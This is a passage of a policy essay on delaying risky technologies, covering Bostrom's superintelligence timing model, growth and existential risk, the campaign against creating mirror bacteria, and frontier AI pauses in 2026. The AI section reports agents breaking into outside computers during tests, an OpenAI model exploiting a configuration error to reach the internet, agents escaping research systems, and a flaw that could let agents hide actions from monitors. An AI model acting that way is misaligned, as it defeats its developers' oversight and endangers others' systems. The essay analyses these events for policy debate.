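- **Conflict.** Governments compete harder for a technology they now see as vital, cheat on an agreement, or accuse one another of cheating.
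- **Politics at home.** A recession makes people more hostile to one another, some campaigners become violent, and AI companies unite to play down the risks.
- **Overhang.** AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- **Too much success.** A temporary pause becomes permanent, or the system that enforces it makes the world more totalitarian.

Each of these could happen, but Bostrom gave no probabilities, so the length of the list is little guide to whether a pause would do more harm than good. They are also unlikely to all happen together. A weak pause that moves AI work abroad, for example, is unlikely to end AI development forever. Bostrom noted that tight worldwide enforcement makes a permanent ban more likely, while loose enforcement leaves the work to countries that refuse to join. He also thought even a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research.

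He most favoured a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimated the current lead at only a few months. If every developer follows his advice to move quickly at first, none may have enough of a lead to pause later.

### Whose lives count, and who decides

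Bostrom's restriction to people alive today has drawn the most criticism. Häggström wrote in *Full speed ahead!* that it shocked him, because Bostrom's earlier work had emphasised the huge number of people who might live in the far future. Bostrom said he was leaving future generations for later work, but Häggström replied that Bostrom was still responsible for what he chose to publish first, and feared that policymakers would treat the results as advice. Bostrom wrote that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, though he also offered his slogan as a possible practical upshot.

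The restriction changes the answer a great deal. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, an individual death from old age is not a catastrophe, so m is the yearly risk of extinction instead of the ordinary death rate. In the simple rule, with p starting at 30 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait depends on m as follows:

| What m measures | m | Launch when p reaches | Wait |
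|---|---|---|---|
| An average person's chance of dying | 2.5% | 20% | 4 years |
| Extinction, if quite likely | 0.1% | 1% | 34 years |
| Extinction, if unlikely | 0.01% | 0.1% | 57 years |

On the same assumptions, someone alive today who expects to live ten more years should want to launch now, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait about seven years. Bostrom accepted that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and argued that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the ideal delay. He thought concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents would roughly cancel out.

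Häggström doubted that most people want what the model assumes. He thought they would find the offer of a thousand-year life absurd if it came with even a 1 percent chance that AI kills them in 2030. This is a guess, but Bostrom similarly wrote that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The version of his model that gives diminishing value to extra years partly accounts for such caution, but not for people's concern for descendants they will never meet.

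Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thought it was too much to ask that everybody agree to superintelligence, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority. This objection would stand even if Bostrom's figures were right. A surgeon who is sure an operation will help still has to ask the patient, and a few companies building superintelligence would be making the decision for everybody. People who die during a pause won't have consented to it either, but most of us think risking people's lives needs more justification than failing to rescue them.

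The assumption about ageing also matters. If some other treatment greatly reduced death rates, people could reasonably wait much longer for AGI. In one scenario with a risk of 80 percent, such a treatment lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years. Bostrom modelled this possibility but did not estimate how likely it is. In the PDF of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. A copy on a discussion forum has "plausible" instead of "clear", and "plausible" fits the evidence better.

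### Growth and existential risk

Other researchers have favoured speed for a reason that takes future generations into account. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. The economist Philip Trammell co-wrote later versions of the paper.

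Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, began with state risk, in which each level of technology carries its own yearly chance of catastrophe. Faster progress takes the world through the same levels in less time. If the world spends 40 years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the chance of a catastrophe during that period is about 18 percent. At twice the speed, it spends 20 years there and the chance is about 10 percent.

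Going faster helps only if a safe stage follows. If none does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and going faster only brings it sooner. Stopping for good would also end in catastrophe, because the world would face some constant risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagined sending the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, they would fail.

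They expected later stages to be safer because richer societies spend more on safety. As people get richer, they value extra purchases less and staying alive more, so a sensible government accepts tighter limits on dangerous technology. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds this argument consistent with the dramatic rise in health care's share of spending. That evidence is encouraging but modest, because people buy health care largely for themselves and their families, whereas no country gets the full benefit of what it spends on preventing human extinction.

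Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that faster progress can raise or lower total step risk. In their model, the yearly risk grows with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology is equally dangerous whether it arrives early or late, so speed doesn't change the total. Doubling the speed doubles the total if ζ is 2, and cuts it by about 30 percent if ζ is 0.5. Stopping completely is always safest in this model, since the dangerous experiments never happen. Good policy makes it more likely that faster progress lowers the total, because some precautions, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, cover many experiments at once.

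In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combined the two kinds of risk and concluded that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate is finite if crowding experiments together makes them more dangerous.

This gives little support to rushing one dangerous line of research, because the main result is about all technology speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed that if safety measures improve on their own schedule, speeding up only the dangerous technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. They also accepted that differential technological development may work better against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. In their model, growth reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner,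 so they weren't arguing against regulation.

That part of the model assumes that governments choose well, which readers have disputed since the first draft. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The United States is far richer now than in 1950, and it still keeps thousands of nuclear weapons. Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, worried about a world where risk is low now but would become very high with AGI. If that period of high risk is unavoidable, going faster still shortens it. But if people can delay it while safety research reduces the risk, they have a reason to wait, as in the simple rule.

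Both papers favour speed, but neither confirms the other. Bostrom's result depends on the 170,000 deaths a day, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't count as a catastrophe. Their result depends on existing dangers that general progress would reduce, whereas Bostrom's would hold even if the risk of extinction without AI were zero. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, and who thinks superintelligence is a single dangerous step that is getting safer, could reject both arguments and favour waiting decades.

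## Mirror bacteria and the choice to stop early

Mirror bacteria are a dangerous technology that wouldn't protect anybody from other dangers, so the simple rule for waiting gives no reason to hurry. They are also the clearest current test of the delay argument in artificial life, because nobody has made one and several scientists who once hoped to do so now want everybody to stop.

### What they would be

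Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses just one form of each. The building blocks of its proteins are left-handed, and those of its DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these reversed molecules. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, so mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody builds them.

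Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and often can't recognise reversed ones. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments showing that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger the production of antibodies. Bacteria regularly get through small gaps in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, which could be almost any animal or plant. Outdoors, the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them.

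A mirror bacterium might struggle to grow in nature, because much of the food there would have the wrong handedness for it. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that it would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough to support growth in many places, including inside animals. The immune argument is also uncertain. Ireland (2026) notes in *Danger in the mirror* that some of the sugars that help immune systems tell their own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species.

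Stich assessed the risk of recombinant DNA research by multiplying the chances of each step towards an epidemic. If the same method is applied to mirror bacteria, Ellington's objection concerns the chances that they would survive in nature and compete with other microbes. Biologists could measure the survival of laboratory *E. coli* by feeding it to volunteers, but nobody can measure the survival of mirror bacteria without making some. The chance of escape isn't negligible, because accidents happen even in high-security laboratories.

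Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away, and two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. A third, James Smith, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate it would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion, starting from today's knowledge. These are guesses about a project that nobody has attempted in full, and the date could change. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that in 2026 University of Minnesota researchers assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is made of ordinary molecules and isn't alive in the usual sense, but biologists are clearly getting better at assembling such parts.

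### The warning in *Science*

A group of scientists had already raised the problem in 1992, Ireland reports, warning in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". But funders treated the idea of mirror organisms as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a team about $4 million to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells (Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million). Chinese and European funders supported related work. Also in 2019, Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt at MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror life.

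Esvelt was one of the 38 scientists who published the warning in December 2024, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and its members worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil. George Church, John Glass and Craig Venter, who had spent decades on synthetic life, signed the warning. So did Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, two biochemists who had hoped to help create mirror life.

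In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Adamala described how she changed her mind. She had been working on one part of the problem and wasn't equipped to think about ecology or medicine. Although she also studied the safety of synthetic biology, she missed the danger until other people showed her the evidence. She thinks the case shows that scientists can regulate themselves, but also that they were lucky.

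The warning is more credible because some of its authors were giving up their own goal, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. That doesn't make their forecast right, and Asimov Press points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

The group made several requests:

- Nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones designed to survive only in a laboratory, unless compelling evidence shows that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.
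- Authorities should not permit research that aims to create them, and funders should say publicly that they won't pay for it.
- Governments should consider further laws, monitor sales of some specialised materials and prevent the production of a few components that would bring the goal close.
- Research on mirror molecules for medicine, and most research on ordinary synthetic cells, should continue.

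The group rejected built-in safeguards because they wouldn't stay in place. A bacterium that depends on a laboratory nutrient might evolve to live without it, and someone who wanted to cause harm could remove the dependence. Once one laboratory had succeeded, others could copy its methods and leave out the safeguards.

### From a warning to a funding ban

In February 2025, at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that mirror life should not be created unless future research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. Meetings followed that year at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. Several American funders said they would not support work aimed at mirror life. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its list of topics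 with potential for misuse.

International bodies then took up the issue. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) said that mirror life appears to offer few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of a self-replicating mirror organism "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. None of these bodies can compel laboratories to comply.

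The strongest rule so far is the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, which adds the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote, to the gain-of-function research that federal agencies may not fund. The policy affects privately funded work only indirectly. Universities that take federal funds for life sciences must report any such work done with other money, and an institution that takes no federal funds but ignores the policy may lose its chance of getting them later. A company that never wants a federal grant could lawfully do this work until Congress acts.

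Scientists and officials met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026, but there is still no binding worldwide ban. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies hadn't declared even a narrow moratorium on research that would lead directly to mirror life. His disappointment is understandable. If nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria, a narrow ban would disrupt almost no research today, and it would be harder to pass once a company had invested in the work.

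### Where to stop

Almost everybody in the debate agrees that nobody should make mirror bacteria now. They disagree about the research that leads towards them.

Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, called the warning "strong but incomplete" because it gave too little guidance on which earlier steps to allow. The five, including Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, who had also signed the warning, feared that scientists might read it as allowing everything short of the last step, or as forbidding any work that might someday help create mirror bacteria, which at the extreme would cover all of biochemistry. They proposed barriers along the path, where research would stop while scientists and the public weighed the benefits and risks of going further.

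For Evans and colleagues, a good barrier is clear enough that nobody can cross it by accident, and it marks a morally important difference. They suggested five candidates. The two earliest concern the ribosome, the machinery in cells that makes proteins. Stopping before anyone builds an ordinary ribosome from scratch would be the most cautious choice, but it would rule out a lot of useful biology that has nothing to do with mirror life. Stopping before a mirror ribosome would rule out less, and they thought it could serve as the prohibited step "for now". The later barriers are enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane, making a cell that can reproduce, and making one that can reproduce outside a laboratory. They considered these weaker because by then people might have invested too much to stop.

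Their model is the line in human gene editing between changing a patient's own cells and changing cells that pass the edit on to children. They say this line has held for 50 years. Nearly everyone has respected it, but He Jiankui crossed it in 2018. His edits affected only a few children and their possible descendants, whereas crossing the last barrier to mirror bacteria even once might be irreversible.

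Gerald Epstein of RAND, an American policy research institute, made a related criticism in Issues in Science and Technology. He thought the barriers would work well for researchers who follow rules but took too little account of people who want to cause a catastrophe. Such people can't do the long and expensive basic research themselves, so "the way to stop them is to not do their work for them". He wanted a wide gap between permitted research and a mirror organism, even though this might rule out some useful science.

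Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory is working towards a mirror ribosome, didn't sign the warning and has defended the research. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on basic work that could have medical benefits. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and often doesn't react to them, so drugs made from them could last longer and cause fewer immune reactions. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, is already made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Zhu has also suggested mirror enzymes that might break down plastic. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* quotes his warning that some mirror molecules could prove toxic, or so useful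 that they become pollutants.

These are good reasons to protect research on mirror molecules in general, but they may not justify building a mirror ribosome. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, says that chemists can't yet make some promising mirror molecules in large amounts, and that mass production is a key motive for developing mirror organisms. A mirror ribosome might make these molecules in bulk without any living cell. It could therefore remove both the best commercial reason for creating mirror bacteria and one of the main obstacles to creating them. WHO thinks that better chemistry could supply enough of these molecules for medicine. If so, a mirror ribosome isn't worth the risk. Fady opposes making one, but said he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once the method was public.

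The UK Government's note describes another possible limit, on the length of mirror DNA. Short strands would remain available for drugs and diagnostic tests, but nobody could make a whole mirror genome. A maximum length is easier to write into a sales rule than a judgement about a researcher's intentions, and suppliers could help to enforce it.

Ellington objected to acting so early, and compared it to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime 30 years later. The comparison would be fair for a ban on all mirror chemistry, but not for a ban on mirror bacteria alone. Transistors had enormous uses and no good substitute, while mirror bacteria have few known uses, and chemists may be able to achieve the same things in other ways.

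### Would somebody else do it anyway?

Very few groups could continue this work at present. According to a 2025 article in Think Global Health, no scientist was known to still have the long-term goal of creating mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated such a goal, though this may refer to projects that have since changed direction. In the displacement test, L is close to zero because the people who stopped have no obvious replacements.

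Anyone who took up the abandoned research would also gain little. Kalra and colleagues think somebody might still try because they reject the warnings, believe the risks can be controlled, or hope to make a biological weapon that can be aimed. Governments should worry most about the weapon, even though it makes little sense for a state to build one that might spread to its own crops and citizens. Soviet officials built a huge biological weapons programme partly because they believed the Americans were still running one. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work openly with other countries, particularly China. A public promise may not be enough, since Soviet officials didn't believe Nixon when he promised to end the American biological weapons programme.

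Premise 1 is much stronger over several decades. Sebastian Oehm, who also co-wrote the warning, told Roberts in *Mirror Microbes* that "the default path of technological progress" leads towards mirror life, because people develop most of the necessary tools for other purposes. This is a form of overhang, since a ban on the final step wouldn't stop the tools from getting better and cheaper. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects falling costs to widen the range of people who could try. The first group to break a ban in 2060 might need far less than $500 million.

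A ban has to last, and the chance of a breach accumulates over the years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that once the tools are mature there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that somebody makes and releases a mirror bacterium. The chance of at least one release over 50 years would be about 5 percent. Careful scientists who built one first wouldn't prevent a later release, and they would show others that it can be done and how to do it. If that raised the yearly chance to 1 percent, the chance over 50 years would be about 39 percent.

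Premise 2 fails here for mirror bacteria because, if Epstein is right, careless researchers depend on careful ones. The premise assumes that the two groups compete to do the same work, so that the careless researchers take over when the careful ones stop. When American officials gave up biological weapons, they reasoned much as Epstein does.

### Preparing without making one

Premise 4 would still have some force if making the organism were the only way to develop a defence, but scientists can learn a good deal without making it. They found the danger by analysing existing evidence, and they can test whether immune systems react to mirror molecules that aren't part of any living thing. Fady thinks this should be checked next and that it shouldn't be hard for a funded laboratory. Computer simulations by his centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

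Mirror bacteria may also be detectable. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* describes a proposal by researchers at two British universities to add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists. They could develop the method on ordinary cells, since a mirror cell should give a reversed signal. They haven't run any tests yet.

Nobody can find out for certain whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones without making them, so this question will stay open. Ellington disagrees with the warning mainly on this point. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience warns that even research into defences could speed up the threat if it filled every gap in knowledge, so it has published a list of questions that it considers safe to study.

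Having a real mirror bacterium to study would help researchers design drugs, but drugs would solve only part of the problem. The WHO says it should be possible to develop new medicines and vaccines for people, but hard to make and distribute enough of them in time. We probably couldn't protect every other species that might be affected. Early work on recombinant DNA showed that people could contain the bacteria it produced, but if early work on mirror bacteria showed that people couldn't contain them, the finding would come too late to be useful.

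### Easier or harder to restrain than AI

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that mirror bacteria should be easier to control than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has made any and they don't seem to offer substantial benefits. Both reasons also set them apart from frontier AI, which hundreds of millions of people already use and which earns its developers a lot of money. A government can ban mirror bacteria without taking a product away from anyone or closing an industry. Chinese scientists signed the first warning, and no country has announced a race. A ban on mirror bacteria is also easier to define, because a self-replicating organism made of reversed molecules is a much more precise category than an AI system that is too capable.

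In other ways mirror bacteria are harder to restrain than AI. The highest estimate of the cost of making them is $1 billion, which many governments and some individuals could afford. Buyers spent about that much on AI chips every day and a half at the end of 2025. Biologists can work in an ordinary building, while the largest AI systems need data centres that draw as much power as a city. AI developers also release a series of systems whose faults people can study, but Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism, and after that it may be too late to respond. A treaty on mirror bacteria might therefore fail if one group succeeded in making them, whereas a treaty on AI might survive a small violation.

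Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that an AI model more powerful than any at that time could greatly shorten the path to a mirror bacterium. The American policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even research to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Instead, a group of officials is assigned to monitor that work.

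## Restraint in frontier AI from 2023 to 2026

Mirror-life researchers stopped before anybody had a product to sell, but some of the people who feared AI founded companies to build it, and they used the delay argument to explain why. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

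Altman's email combines premise 1 with a version of premise 2 in which Google is the less trustworthy developer. It also assumes that a careful developer would replace a careless one, but Google kept going, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it speed up. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more attention to safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The founders could all truthfully say that others would build AI anyway, but each new company intensified the race.

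Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a more careful defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says he wanted a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them, and he denies that the aim was to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He doubts that the trade is worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

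### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, imposed by governments if the companies didn't agree quickly. They also hoped developers and lawmakers would use the time to set up regulators and auditors. No major developer agreed to pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his AI company xAI four months later.

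Amodei still thinks the letter came too early. In September 2026, he argued that the AI models of 2023 couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone, and he compared studying their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). This is a good reason to doubt that a pause in 2023 would have taught safety researchers much. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the letter, since lawmakers didn't need a dangerous model to start setting up auditors.

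In January 2026 Amodei argued that stopping AI development wouldn't work even if every company in the democracies agreed, because authoritarian countries would continue. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a case for the change, since a company that pauses when it isn't ahead may achieve little and fall behind. But the new policy lets Anthropic keep developing in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

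### Why the companies slowed down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause itself.

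Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories disagreed about a lot. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks while it improved security. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

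In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that more capable agents could do far more damage than the ones that had escaped OpenAI's control. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

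1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities may grow, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, while keeping advanced chips away from China.

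Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eight days later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models.

In November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. These are the main things the two companies held back in 2026:

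| Developer | What it held back | Length | What ended or would end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Release of its Mythos model | About four months | Release in June |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (a later stage of training) for models meant for release | Two weeks | Safer research systems and more monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Software repairs and blocked internet access |
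| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, in Anthropic's judgement |

Anthropic also began keeping each new frontier model out of research on stronger models for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Even if training a successor took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The longer wait could therefore matter a lot if AI learns to build its successors quickly. It would matter much less while training takes months, because developers could do other work during the wait.

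### Did rivals overtake them?

There is no sign yet that a rival overtook either company because of a pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are poor evidence of displacement, because Google must have begun work on them well before Anthropic's November delay.

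It's also hard to find a rival that slowed down in response. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal in September, but they could do that without slowing down themselves. OpenAI stopped training, but it was dealing with its own models' escapes and had already paused once before Amodei's essay appeared.

The pauses were probably too short to show much in any case. If effective computing grows about fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier overhang example, 11 days of progress increase it by less than 10% and six weeks by about 40%. The companies also did other research during the pauses. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.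 A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it in six weeks, but outsiders would struggle to see this in test scores. The delay, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also hasn't ended, and pretraining won't start before January.

Outsiders can't check the dates either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its IPO documents. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so some delay probably did happen. But it did the company little harm in the short run. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, perhaps partly because index funds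 had to buy them.

OpenAI's September pause in training helped it learn something about safety, contrary to premise 4. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems before it resumed training on 1 October, but the fixes may not be complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, and the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

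### Would China take over the work?

Most American opponents of a slowdown worry more about China than about other American companies. They usually assume that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers get much of their speed by following American ones.

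Followers catch up mainly through distillation, training their own models on the answers of a stronger one. They can also use techniques others have already proved, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding behind the leader to avoid the wind.

Its estimate starts from the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier, about seven months. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation seems to account for roughly the difference, about six and a half months. ChinaTalk's author suspects the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

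If this is right, L in the displacement test could be negative for some kinds of slowdown. If American companies held back new models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so work would slow in both countries. The restriction would then reduce total risk no matter how careless the Chinese developers were.

A limit on computing would take away more of the United States' lead, but less than one might expect, and the country would still be ahead. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American computing shortens the lead by about a quarter of that time, or a little over three months.

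If the United States halted completely instead of slowing down, Chinese developers could catch up with the last American models and then move ahead at their own slower speed, with nobody to follow. So the United States could probably keep its lead if it slowed down somewhat on its own or stopped for a few months, but it would lose that lead if it stopped for years.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and American companies are trying to prevent the practice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If this lasts, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will do less to slow China. The defences may work badly for programming, where China is closest to the United States, because users can see the code a model writes and the tools it uses even when its reasoning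 is hidden. Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, challenges the fear of China in a different way. Abiri argues that the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race depends on three false promises.

- **A lasting lead.** AI capabilities spread so fast that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months.
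- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, so deregulation may not speed anything up.
- **Better national security.** Weaker rules make it easier for enemies to spread false information and for small groups to build biological weapons. In the long run, they encourage countries to deploy AI that nobody can control.

His first point is partly right, but the percentages exaggerate it, because gaps in test scores shrink when every model approaches the maximum, even if one country remains months ahead. His second point is a good reply to people who oppose audits or safety tests, but it doesn't help the case for pacing, which is supposed to slow development. Much of the research he draws on for the second point concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

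His third point is the most important here. If racing makes everyone less safe, even the winner may not be secure. A country could accept this and still prefer winning a dangerous race to losing it, so whether to slow down depends on what the other side will do.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by several. A developer acting alone needs no one's permission to "burn a lead", which means using its head start to spend more time on safety, or to drop out of the race. But a lead of a few months allows only a few months of extra safety work, and if a developer drops out, the others remain as dangerous as before.

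Premise 2 is therefore a serious objection to dropping out. It is a weaker objection to a leader slowing down only while it stays ahead, and it mostly disappears if every capable developer slows down together, though the danger then is that someone cheats.

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be wrong. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, with these chances of human extinction:

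| | Rival races | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **You race and get there first** | 50 percent; you lead the world if people survive | 50 percent; you lead the world if people survive |
| **You go slowly** | 60 percent; your rival leads if people survive | 10 percent; power is somewhere in between |

A country should race if its rival does, but if the rival goes slowly, racing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, which is probably not worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each country prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, so convincing people that the other side will cheat can lead it to cheat.

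How bad a country thinks its rival's victory would be affects the answer. Suppose it values a world that it leads at 100, extinction at 0, a world its rival leads at v, and shared power halfway between 100 and v. If its rival is going slowly, racing is worth 50 and going slowly is worth

0.9 × (100 + v) / 2

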